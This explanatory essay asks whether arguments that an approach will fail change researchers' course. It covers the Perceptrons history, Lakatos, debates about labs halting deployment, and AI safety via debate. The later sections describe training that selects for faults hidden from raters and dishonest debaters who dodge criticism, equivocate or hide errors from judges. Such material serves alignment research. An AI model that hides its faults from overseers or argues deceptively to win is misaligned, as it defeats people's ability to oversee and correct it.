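# How arguments that an approach will fail affect whether researchers change course

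## What makes an argument against an approach persuasive, and how to tell whether it changed anything

Researchers who want to solve a hard technical problem usually have to commit to one approach years before anyone can know whether it works. Meanwhile, critics tell them it will fail. Some critics can point to the step where the approach breaks down, while others only feel that the plan is too simple or that similar plans have disappointed before. In artificial intelligence, many of these disputes now concern alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A laboratory that persists with an alignment method that cannot work may find out only after it has released the system.

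Good arguments do not always stop bad projects. Examples in AI range from a 1969 mathematical proof about simple neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between small units) to the stoppages at AI companies in 2026. They include strong arguments that led almost nobody to change course, and researchers who stopped although nobody had shown that they must fail.

### Strength, clarity and evidence

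A failure argument gives a specific reason why an approach will not achieve its aim, whereas a vague doubt is a claim that the approach might not work, without saying how it would fail. A senior scientist who calls a project hopeless but gives no reason is still expressing a vague doubt, however confidently. If a student remarks that the glue may melt at the planned temperature, that is the start of a failure argument, even though it is tentative. Many failure arguments rest on a counterexample, a description of one situation in which the approach would fail.

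Suppose a team plans to block a list of forbidden words to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make explosives. Critics could argue that the plan cannot work, probably won't work, or may not work, and the strength of their argument is how much they claim. A critic makes a strong claim by arguing that no word list can succeed because a user can always describe a substance without naming it, and a weak one by arguing that the list may miss some foreign words.

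Clarity is how easily the people who must decide can follow and check the argument. If the critic types an innocent-looking question in front of the team's manager and the chatbot prints the recipe, the manager can follow and check the point in ten seconds. She might not be able to follow sixty pages of formal language theory that establish the same conclusion. The evidential basis is what supports the argument, whether proof, experiment, incident, analogy or judgement. For example, a critic who tried a thousand reworded questions and got two hundred past the chatbot's word list is arguing from experiment, while one who recalls that word lists did little against junk e-mail is arguing from analogy.

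In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behaviour and developers train the model to earn high ratings. He compared it to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others, so customers still have problems that the executive can't see. Wentworth argued that training on ratings similarly selects for behaviour whose faults the raters systematically overlook. Engineers normally improve a design by noticing problems and fixing them, which they can't do when the problems are hidden.

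Wentworth described the mechanism explicitly, and anyone who has worked in an office can follow it. But he based the argument on an analogy, and he claimed only that the method raises risk, allowing that it would probably fix some problems in the short run. He also considered the objection that companies reward concealment all the time and humanity has survived. He answered that twentieth-century human abilities made it hard to wipe out the species. That may well be right, but it means ordinary experience with concealment has not tested his most serious conclusion.

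The essay also illustrates well why clarity depends on the listener. A medieval lord watches an enemy's technologist run water through a heap of dung and mix the product with charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another assures him that the ceremony lets the enemy see the lord's castle from afar. The warning is obvious to a modern chemist, but the lord lacks the background knowledge to tell which adviser is wrong, even after hearing them argue. He could run the experiment himself, but he would have to mix explosives in his own yard on the instructions of someone he has no reason to trust. A decision-maker may therefore hear a correct failure argument with a precise mechanism as just one of several opinions he can't verify.

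### What people can do with a criticism

The team with the word list can change course by abandoning the list, moving some of its engineers to another method, adjusting the list to handle the critic's question, or pausing the chatbot's release while it investigates. It can also dispute the criticism, or ignore it and carry on.

Researchers can change their opinion of an approach without changing course. An engineer may privately accept that the word list will fail and keep extending it because the contract has a year left. Continuing also doesn't prove that the criticism had no merit or that the team was stubborn, because critics are sometimes mistaken, and even when they are right, the team sometimes has no better approach to try.

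### A worked example

Suppose a team gives its current approach a 30% chance of success and the best alternative 20%. Switching would waste time and experience equivalent to 5 percentage points, so the alternative's chance is effectively 15%. Assume that success is equally valuable by either route and that the team cannot pursue both. Before anyone criticises the current approach, the team should stay with it.

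Now a critic voices a vague doubt. Ambitious plans attract such doubts whether or not they are sound, so suppose that critics would voice this one about 80% of approaches that work and 95% of approaches that fail. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares the two ways in which the team could have come to hear the doubt:

- The approach works and critics doubt it anyway: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24
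- The approach fails and critics doubt it: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665
- Chance that it works, given the doubt: 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.665) = 0.265, or about 27%

Since 27% is still well above 15%, the team is right to stay. Suppose instead that the critic produces a counterexample and the team checks it carefully. Some approaches that eventually work also run into a sound counterexample, which their developers later find a way round. Say that a counterexample of this kind would survive checking for 10% of working approaches and 60% of failing ones:

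- The approach works and the counterexample survives: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03
- The approach fails and the counterexample survives: 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42
- Chance that it works, given the counterexample: 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.42) = 0.067, or about 7%

The team should now switch. Whether a criticism justifies switching depends on how much more often it would arise against a failing approach than against a working one. This ratio is 6 for the counterexample and about 1.2 for the vague doubt, and with these figures a ratio of about 2.4 is enough. Six vague doubts would also be enough if they were independent, but they seldom are, because critics read each other's work.

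Clarity matters because it affects how well the team can check the argument. If the team cannot tell a sound counterexample from a clever mistake, it has to ask how often critics would produce something equally impressive against approaches that work and against approaches that fail. If those rates are 50% and 70%, the team's estimate that its approach will work falls only to about 23%. The team then reasonably stays with the approach, even if the counterexample is correct.

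A team's initial confidence also affects whether it changes course. A second team that started with 60% confidence in the same approach and accepted everything the critic said about the checked counterexample would drop to 20% and continue. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the team had refused to listen.

The decision depends as much on the alternative as on the criticism. The table varies the alternative's value, after subtracting what the team would lose by switching, and keeps the first team's other figures the same.

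| Net value of the alternative | No criticism (30%) | Vague doubt (27%) | Checked counterexample (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | stay | switch | switch |
| 15% | stay | stay | switch |
| 5% | stay | stay | stay |

Even a vague doubt is reason enough for a team to switch approaches when a good alternative is readily available, but if the alternative is poor, the team keeps its current one even after a counterexample cuts the chance of success by more than three quarters.

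### When nothing better exists

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos came to a similar view in the early 1970s from the history of physics. He studied "research programmes", sequences of theories that share a hard core, which scientists protect by changing the assumptions around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he called a programme progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the theories predict nothing new or their new predictions turn out false.

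Lakatos denied that a proof of inconsistency or an awkward experimental result could by itself defeat a research programme. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, for example, progressed very fast despite its inconsistent foundations. Lakatos used "reject" to mean deciding to stop working on a programme, and he thought the objective reason to do so was a rival that explained the programme's past successes and then went further. Scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtook it, and even afterwards, as long as they admitted its poor record; "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He was much stricter with institutions, writing that journals should refuse such a programme's papers and research foundations should refuse to fund it.

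It is less certain whether he thought that nobody *ought* to quit an approach without a replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points to his contempt for Marxism, which in his view had made bold predictions that failed and then explained each failure after the event. He seems to have thought it permissible to give up Marxism without a better theory of capitalism. On this reading, scientists rarely leave an approach before something better comes along, but it is permissible for them to do so.

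In *String Theory and General Methodology*, Johansson and Matsubara (2009) applied Lakatos's standard to the ongoing dispute over string theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings and aims to unify the forces of nature. Critics had argued that physicists should give it up because decades of work had yielded no new testable predictions. Johansson and Matsubara agreed that the programme was degenerating by Lakatos's criterion, but they found no progressive rival, so they had no basis in Lakatos for advising anyone to leave. They also noted that he gave no usable rule for when to quit, since his principles can justify both leaving and staying.

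String theory's early history fits the pattern. It began around 1970 as a theory of the strong force, which acts inside atomic nuclei, and most of its researchers left when quantum field theory made progress on the same problem. Putting numbers on the choice, as in the worked example, provides the rule that Lakatos did not. But people can use that rule only if they agree on the numbers, most of which are guesses in a real dispute.

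Lakatos was thinking of people who risk their own careers on a theory. A company that relies on an unsound safety method also puts its customers at risk, and perhaps many others, so its alternatives ought to include not building or not releasing the system yet. People disagree about how leaders value that option.

### Whether leaders stop for problems they understand

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, called a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can recognise and understand it. He argued that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow its deployment, while a legible problem appears unsolved. But they may go ahead when the unsolved problem is illegible, meaning that it is obscure, hard to understand or hidden in a common blind spot. Dai acknowledged that real problems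 lie on a spectrum between the two.

He concluded that if legible problems hold up deployment, solving one brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Such work could have little value or even do harm, whereas making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. His examples of problems that companies insist on solving before release were a model that expresses a wish for human extinction and one that helps terrorists on request.

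Several commenters disputed the premise, which one of them named the "halt assumption". This commenter wrote that unsolved alignment problems were already visible and nobody in charge was halting anything. For example, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected competitive pressure to force a release even if someone showed leaders that there was a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved safety problems. That commenter thought leaders' alarming tolerance for risk was a bigger obstacle than the obscurity of the problems.

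A third thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic or its competitors would slow down because their model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, was poor. The companies would ship the worse spec on the same schedule. Another explanation was that leaders already understand the alignment problem, but would have to give up too much to wait, which is the only remedy available.

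These commenters were saying that competition puts companies in the bottom row of the worked example's table, where even a checked counterexample does not justify a switch. It is harder to tell whether the companies' conduct up to 2025 supports this claim. Another commenter observed that the systems released so far were not very dangerous, and a leader who tolerates a known flaw in a fairly harmless product might still refuse to accept the same flaw in a dangerous one. The Pentagon contract is a single incident, and it concerns a customer's decision about offensive output.

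Dai replied that his argument survives if one replaces "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". This change works for his purpose, which was to advise researchers on what to work on. But the revised argument no longer predicts whether clear arguments stop laboratories, which is the more interesting question, because it defines the relevant problems as the ones likely to stop deployment. Dai and his critics had only judgement and a few incidents to go on, and he wrote before the stoppages of 2026, which were a better test of the question.

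### Judging what caused a change

When a laboratory drops an approach after someone criticises it, people often credit the criticism too readily. Lakatos's case histories are useful here because he wrote them to counter the popular belief that a decisive experiment ends a theory immediately.

An argument can have caused a change of course only if it reached the decision-makers beforehand, and the length of the delay is also informative. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and treated the discrepancy as one unsolved puzzle among many. Physicists came to regard it as a refutation only after Einstein's theory had explained it better. When the delay is that long, it helps to check what happened just before researchers changed course, which in this case was the arrival of a rival theory.

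A short gap before researchers change course can mislead too. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average, not in each atomic event. Two experiments quickly contradicted the theory, and physicists dropped it at once. The philosopher Karl Popper credited the experiments. Lakatos thought they were only part of the reason, because the far more powerful quantum theory of Heisenberg and Schrödinger appeared in the same period. The dates fit both accounts. Bohr's opinions don't settle the question either, since he dropped the theory but believed for years afterward that physics would have to give up strict conservation of energy.

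The decision-makers' stated reasons are the most direct evidence, and they are strongest when people wrote them down at the time or had something to lose by admitting them. Later accounts tend to make events seem neater than they were. Leading physicists resisted the neutrino, a then unobserved particle that rescued energy conservation, for years, but according to one popular history that Lakatos quoted, physicists accepted it "after only the briefest vacillation". A company may also cite a scientific argument for closing a project when its reason was to save money, or cite its priorities when it had lost confidence in the method.

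An investigator should therefore also look for other explanations, especially money, departing staff and competition. If the engineer who maintained the word list resigned in the month of the critic's demonstration, the demonstration may have had little to do with the project's end. But an argument can also work through one of these other causes. A critic may persuade a funder but not the researchers, who then change course because they lose their funding. The argument helped cause the change even though the researchers never accepted it. Lakatos recommended something close to this when he told foundations not to fund degenerating programmes.

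The remaining test is to look at others who heard the same argument. If ten groups heard it and only one stopped, that group probably stopped for a reason of its own, such as a better alternative or a nervous sponsor. If groups that hadn't heard the argument stopped at the same time, that is also evidence that the argument wasn't the cause. In 1936 the physicist Robert Shankland published measurements that seemed to revive the discarded theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater. Paul Dirac, who disliked the direction quantum theory had taken, welcomed the old theory back within months. Bohr, who was by then committed to the new theory, had the experiment repeated at his institute in Copenhagen, and his colleagues there rejected Shankland's result. Because Dirac and Bohr reacted so differently to the same paper, the paper alone cannot explain either man's response.

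## Perceptrons: a proof about simple neural networks and the retreat from the whole field

The best-known story of a mathematical proof stopping a line of AI research concerns the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that such networks cannot perform certain simple-sounding tasks without losing what made them attractive. Few people in American AI worked on neural networks during the following decade, and popular histories often attribute this to the book. A typical example is Lehigh University's library exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, which credits the book's critique with making neural networks temporarily unpopular.

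The sociologist Mikel Olazaran went to the United States in 1989 to interview the people involved. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he found that two of the three main American groups had given up neural networks about three years before *Perceptrons* came out.

### Why a single layer cannot compute XOR

Rosenblatt's team built its first machine, the Mark 1, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, wired largely at random to 512 association units. An association unit switched on when the sum of its incoming signals reached a set threshold. Eight response units then multiplied each signal from the association units by an adjustable number called a weight, added up the results, and switched on if the total reached a threshold. Only the weights on these last connections could change, which is why people call the machine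 a single-layer network even though it had two sets of connections.

To train a perceptron, an operator shows it a pattern and compares its response with the right answer. If a response unit stays off when it should be on, the operator raises the weights on its active connections by a fixed amount, and lowers them if the unit comes on when it should be off. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof that if a correct set of weights exists, this procedure always finds one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky did not believe the claim at first, but later said he had tremendous admiration for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

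For some tasks no correct set exists. Take the smallest possible case, with two inputs connected directly to one output unit. Each input is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), the weights are w₁ and w₂, and the output unit switches on when its total is at least the threshold θ. The task called exclusive-or, or XOR, is to switch on when exactly one of the inputs is on. That sets four conditions:

- Both inputs off, output off: 0 < θ
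- Only the first input on, output on: w₁ ≥ θ
- Only the second input on, output on: w₂ ≥ θ
- Both inputs on, output off: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

Adding one more unit solves the problem. This unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. If each input connects to the output unit with a weight of 1, the output unit's total is 0 when both inputs are off or both are on, and 1 when only one is on, so a threshold of 0.5 makes it switch on only in the last case.

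An association unit in Rosenblatt's machine could do the same job if it happened to receive both inputs. A real perceptron could therefore compute XOR on two inputs, although many retellings give the impression that it couldn't. Its limits appear only when the retina is larger and each association unit can receive input from only a limited part of it.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert complained in their introduction that people used pairs of words such as "local" and "global" or "parallel" and "serial" too loosely to settle arguments. They wanted a precise theory, and they had to restrict the perceptron to get one, because a perceptron with enough association units of unlimited size can compute anything. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of retina points that feed into any one association unit. They thought perceptrons were interesting because they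 combined many small, local observations into a judgement about the whole picture, an advantage that is lost if one unit has to receive the whole picture.

The parity task is to say whether the number of active points on the retina is odd or even. With two points, this is XOR. The university lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* state the general theorem that parity on a retina of n points requires order n, which means that at least one association unit must receive every point, however many units the designer adds. On the Mark 1's retina, that unit would need 400 connections, but the machine allowed 40.

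The proof relies on the fact that rearranging the active points does not change how many there are. If some set of weights computes parity, its average over all rearrangements of the retina therefore computes parity too. After the averaging, the response unit's total depends only on the number of active points, m. If no association unit receives input from more than k points, that total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, the total must cross the threshold each time m increases by one, from 0 to n, the number of points in the retina. That requires n crossings, and a polynomial of degree at most k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

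The connectedness task is to determine whether all the active points form a single connected figure. The required order also grows with the retina, and on a 100-by-100 grid some association units would have to receive input from many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert gave a simpler proof for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small circle of the retina. The proof uses a disconnected figure that is too long for any unit to cover parts of both ends. A small change at either end alone would connect the figure, but making both changes would leave it disconnected.

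The total for the original figure must be below the threshold. The change on the left and the change on the right must each, on its own, raise it to at least the threshold. Since no unit registers both changes, their effects add up, and the total with both is higher still. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the last figure as connected, which is the XOR contradiction on a larger retina.

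Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary serial computer could do both tasks with simple programs, and that testing for connectedness took very little memory. A reader could easily conclude that writing programs made more sense than working on perceptrons.

Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology which holds that scientists can always interpret evidence in more than one way, and he argues that nothing in the book was intrinsically compelling. That seems wrong about the theorems, since none of the critics he quotes disputed them, only whether they mattered. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, pointed out in a 1970 review that people can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. This is a good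 reply for researchers who want to model human perception, but it is less useful to those who have promised the army a machine that recognises tanks in aerial photographs.

### The judgement about multilayer networks

Block also complained that a network with one layer of adjustable weights was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron". Rosenblatt and his colleagues had studied it first because it was the easiest to analyse, and they hoped to move on to networks with several layers. The proofs about parity and connectedness did not rule out these multilayer networks.

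Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer perceptrons in a few sentences near the end of the book. They saw no reason to suppose that the virtues of the single-layer perceptron would carry over to versions with more layers. But they called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines.

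The book therefore contained a very strong failure argument, backed by a proof, and something close to a vague doubt about multilayer networks. The doubt deserved some weight because it came from two people who knew perceptrons extremely well, but they gave no mechanism by which multilayer networks would fail. The doubt was also much harder to check. A mathematician could work through the parity proof, and anyone with school algebra could confirm the XOR result in a few minutes, but the only way to test the doubt was to look for a training method, possibly for years without finding one.

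Readers took the judgement as the book's conclusion and the proofs as evidence for it. Olazaran concludes that AI researchers commonly took the book to show that no kind of neural network was worth pursuing. Papert (1988) parodied the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. In the same essay, which Olazaran quotes, he wrote that the AI field had appropriated the book "as a proof that neural nets were universally bad". According to Papert, more than half of the book reported findings in the perceptron's favour.

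By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion, and Papert had good reason to distance himself from the broad reading. In 1981, however, Minsky had told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". This boast is poor evidence of what the book caused, but it suggests that the broad reading did not trouble him much at the time. Papert also admitted to some hostility behind the research. He and Minsky had thought that misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use were wasting money and effort. Readers who took the book as an attack on the whole field were therefore right about what Minsky and Papert intended, even if they misunderstood what the two had proved.

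### The arguments that circulated before the book

Two groups left before 1969, but Minsky and Papert's arguments may still have influenced them, because researchers had been hearing those arguments for years. In 1961 J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a review article. He noted that extra layers would remove the limits, but that nobody had a general method for training them. In the same journal volume, Minsky wrote that randomly wired networks could probably never learn to recognise the class of figures with two separate parts.

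Rosenblatt was frank about these problems himself. His 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, listed fifteen open questions, including how to train the earlier layers of a network. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising spatial relations, which he called "the most baffling impediments" to progress towards abstract thinking. The figure-background problem is closely related to the connectedness task that Minsky and Papert analysed seven years later.

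Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in the Bronx, and people described their quarrels at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s as a spectator sport. After Papert joined MIT in 1963, he and Minsky set out to turn their objections into theorems. They laid out the book after about three years, then kept finding unresolved questions. Proving just their intuition about connectedness took many months. Researchers who had worked on neural networks in the 1960s confirmed to Olazaran that many of the arguments had affected the field well before the book was published.

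### Who left, and why

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, developed a training rule with his student Marcian Hoff in 1960, independently of Rosenblatt. The rule changes each weight in proportion to the error rather than by a fixed amount. The group's largest machine, a version of its Madaline design, had 1,000 adjustable weights that fed into a fixed final stage, such as a majority vote. Widrow knew that making the final stage adjustable would make such a machine more powerful. In 1962 he reported a procedure for training two layers that had worked in small experiments, but he never managed to turn it into a general method. "We were trying to make that breakthrough", he told Olazaran, and he thought that, if anything, this failure was why he stopped.

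Meanwhile the same training rule was working well in adaptive antennas, which automatically reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used adaptive filters in modems and to remove echoes from long-distance telephone calls. Widrow therefore had an alternative that was better than his existing work, and he could keep using his most valuable result there.

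He dated the change to 1965 or 1966, when he remembered Hoff leaving to join Intel. That can't be quite right, because Intel was founded in 1968. But his group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967, so the change did come before the book. When he read *Perceptrons*, he thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything, and that their results were irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had worked on.

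The second group was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate laboratory in Menlo Park. Charles Rosen and his colleagues had taken up neural networks after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959, looking for engineers who could make better adjustable weights. With money from the US Army, they built Minos, which had 6,600 weights made of magnetic cores. In an early test, which ended when the projector broke down, they trained it to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five errors per pass, and slides it hadn't trained on would have been harder.

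Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, worked on training more than one layer and made little progress. Research money was running out, and Rosen recalled that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". Around 1965 or 1966 the group turned to symbolic AI, in which programs apply rules to symbols such as words and logical statements. Larry Roberts of MIT had impressed two of the group's members, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, with a program that turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched them to known shapes. SRI hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach the group the programming language LISP, and the group later built the well-known mobile robot Shakey.

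Minsky's criticism probably influenced SRI more than it influenced Widrow. Minsky had been a consultant to SRI, and Rosen remembered that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen needed between eighteen months and two years to get money for Shakey from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons. Olazaran thinks Minsky likely influenced SRI's decision to switch.

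He has little direct evidence for this. The SRI researchers he quotes gave as their reasons their own lack of progress, the end of their funding and the appeal of the new methods, and none mentioned a theorem. Their reasons also fit Lakatos's view that scientists usually leave a struggling programme when a more successful rival appears.

The third group was Rosenblatt's own, and he never left the field. In his final years, at Cornell University in Ithaca, he was still working on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak. He knew Minsky's objections as well as anyone, and they didn't persuade him to stop, but he lacked money for the work. He died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

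In 1958 the Office of Naval Research announced its support for Rosenblatt at a press conference, and *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. But the office's grants were only about $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, one of its officials in the 1960s, whereas ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or millions. ARPA provided about three-quarters of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, and it concentrated on a few centres of symbolic AI, including Minsky's at MIT. Those centres also had the best access to digital computers. SRI's neural network group didn't get a digital computer until 1964.

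Denicoff told Olazaran that "well before" the book appeared, Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums because he did not offer a big practical benefit. Another official from the same office, Marshall Yovits, doubted that a large machine would have achieved much with the technology of the time. Rosenblatt's remaining grants then shrank because the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the 1970 defence budget, limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. According to the head of his division at Cornell, Rosenblatt had very little grant money left in the last few months of his life.

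### Whether the book ended the field

Widrow and the SRI group left the field in about 1965 or 1966, before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, so the book did not drive them out. The obstacle that troubled them most was the difficulty of training several layers, which they had discovered in their own laboratories. The earlier talks and articles may have added to their discouragement, but those arguments concerned single-layer networks, whose limits both groups already knew and were trying to get past.

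The interviews are imperfect evidence because Olazaran conducted them more than twenty years after the events, when neural networks were popular again and nobody wanted to say that a book had scared them away. Rosenblatt and Block had both died by then. The dates of the projects and publications support the same conclusion, and they are more reliable than people's memories of their motives.

The book is more likely to have affected people who had not yet chosen a field. Minsky told Bernstein that he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. Stephen Grossberg, who began working on neural networks in the late 1960s and was a professor at MIT until 1975, wrote in 1989 that everyone who managed to continue could attest to the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility. Grossberg had his own grievances against them, but he witnessed the period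 himself. He also kept working on neural networks, which shows that a young researcher could hear the case against them directly and carry on.

Research on neural networks held up better in Europe than in the United States during the 1970s, although Europeans could read the same book. Olazaran notes that the European work was closer to neurobiology and psychology. Those researchers wanted to understand brains, so a proof that a simple network can't compute parity mattered less to them, and they probably also depended less on ARPA's opinion of what counted as AI. If so, the same argument had different effects because its readers had different aims and funders.

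Once most American researchers had left neural network research, others could treat their absence as evidence against it. In 1963, in the most important early collection of AI papers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had justified their preference for symbolic work by calling progress on the neural side "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own approach. But an approach that almost nobody funds will produce few competing hypotheses whether or not it is sound. *Perceptrons* probably prolonged the neglect of neural networks by giving people a respectable reason not to look again, though it is impossible to say by how many years.

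### Back-propagation

Researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s, when they found a practical way to train ones with several layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method, back-propagation, widely known in 1986. It generalises the rule that Widrow and Hoff devised in 1960.

In the 1960s, nobody could work out which weights in the earlier layers of a multilayer network to change when it gave a wrong answer. Units that were either on or off made this worse, because a small change to a weight usually had no effect on the output. Back-propagation uses units whose output rises smoothly as their input increases, which makes it possible to use calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The calculation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. The training program then shifts every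 weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. A network with one intermediate layer can learn XOR in this way.

None of this overturned Minsky and Papert's proofs. A single-layer perceptron still can't compute parity without a unit that receives the whole retina. Back-propagation also lacked the kind of theorem they had said somebody might discover. Rosenblatt's procedure always finds correct weights if they exist, whereas back-propagation can get stuck on weights that are merely better than those nearby. Researchers adopted back-propagation because it usually worked well enough.

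Papert conceded with some humour that neural networks had replaced AI as the favourite child of computational science, according to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) dates the spectacular results of deep neural networks in image recognition and translation from 2010.

The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2026), in *(Multilayer Perceptrons) Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls the sentence about multilayer networks the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. That is harsh on Minsky and Papert, who had labelled it an intuition and asked for someone to test it. Readers who treated it as a theorem had less excuse, because they only had to check which networks the proofs covered.

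## AI safety via debate: an obstacle found by the method's own developers

The people who found the obstacle to AI safety via debate were trying to make the method succeed, and they published it themselves. Minsky and Papert, by contrast, were attacking other people's work and had a rival approach to promote.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two copies of a system argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and the developers train the system to win. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, the best way to win is to give the right answer.

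Beth Barnes, who later tested the idea at OpenAI, used the example of choosing a holiday on the podcast AXRP. One copy of the AI proposes a destination, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready in time. The first replies that she can pay for a faster passport and still spend less than on the flight to the other destination. The judge then only has to compare two prices, not research every possible trip.

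### How a short debate could settle a long argument

A debate covers only a small part of the full case for an answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a system that writes a large change to a computer program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function's steps, and the second disputes a single call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the version in use behaves differently. The judge then only has to look up the version, without reading the rest of the program.

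Suppose an argument has a million steps, and in each round the critic picks the half that contains an error. Twenty rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to a single step, but in every round the critic has to know which half to pick.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported their hopes for debate with a proof that a judge with limited computing power could correctly settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected of real systems. Barnes and Christiano wrote in *Debate update* (2020) that the hope was that trained systems would have clever internal shortcuts and could explain just enough of them for a person to check.

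### The trials at OpenAI

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in the role of the AI systems. Debaters who knew physics argued about problems such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

The judges were online workers who knew little physics. The first recruits judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly, so Barnes and Christiano wrote a screening test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This ensured that the judges could follow an argument but couldn't work out the debate questions for themselves.

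The researchers changed the rules when the dishonest debater found a way to exploit them. In free-form debates, a dishonest debater could dodge criticism by steering the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The researchers therefore made both sides state separate claims and continued the debate on only one of those claims.

Ambiguous words also caused problems. One debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice with the air bubble inside it, depending on which was convenient. The remedy was cross-examination. Developers can save a copy of an AI system when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. The researchers couldn't copy a person, so one of their substitutes was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that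 statement.

The developers also had to decide who would choose the next point to examine. A judge who knows no physics could only guess, so they let the debaters choose, but deducted a small part of the score each time. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's error lies recovers those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no error to find.

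This works only if the honest debater knows where the error is, and in the trials the honest debater often did not.

### An error that neither side can find

A long argument for a wrong answer can contain a mistake that neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is false. For example, a company's accounts might have a thousand entries, one of them wrong. The auditor knows the total is wrong because it doesn't match the bank's figure, but doesn't know which entry caused the error. A judge who can't see the bank's figure and checks one entry at random will find it correct 999 times out of a thousand, compared with every time if the accounts had no errors. The judge would have to check 900 entries to have a 90% chance of finding the error, and debate was meant to make that much checking unnecessary.

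The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. When the researchers laid out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, each argument had about 20 to 30 claims, with much of the argument still unexpanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final small claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

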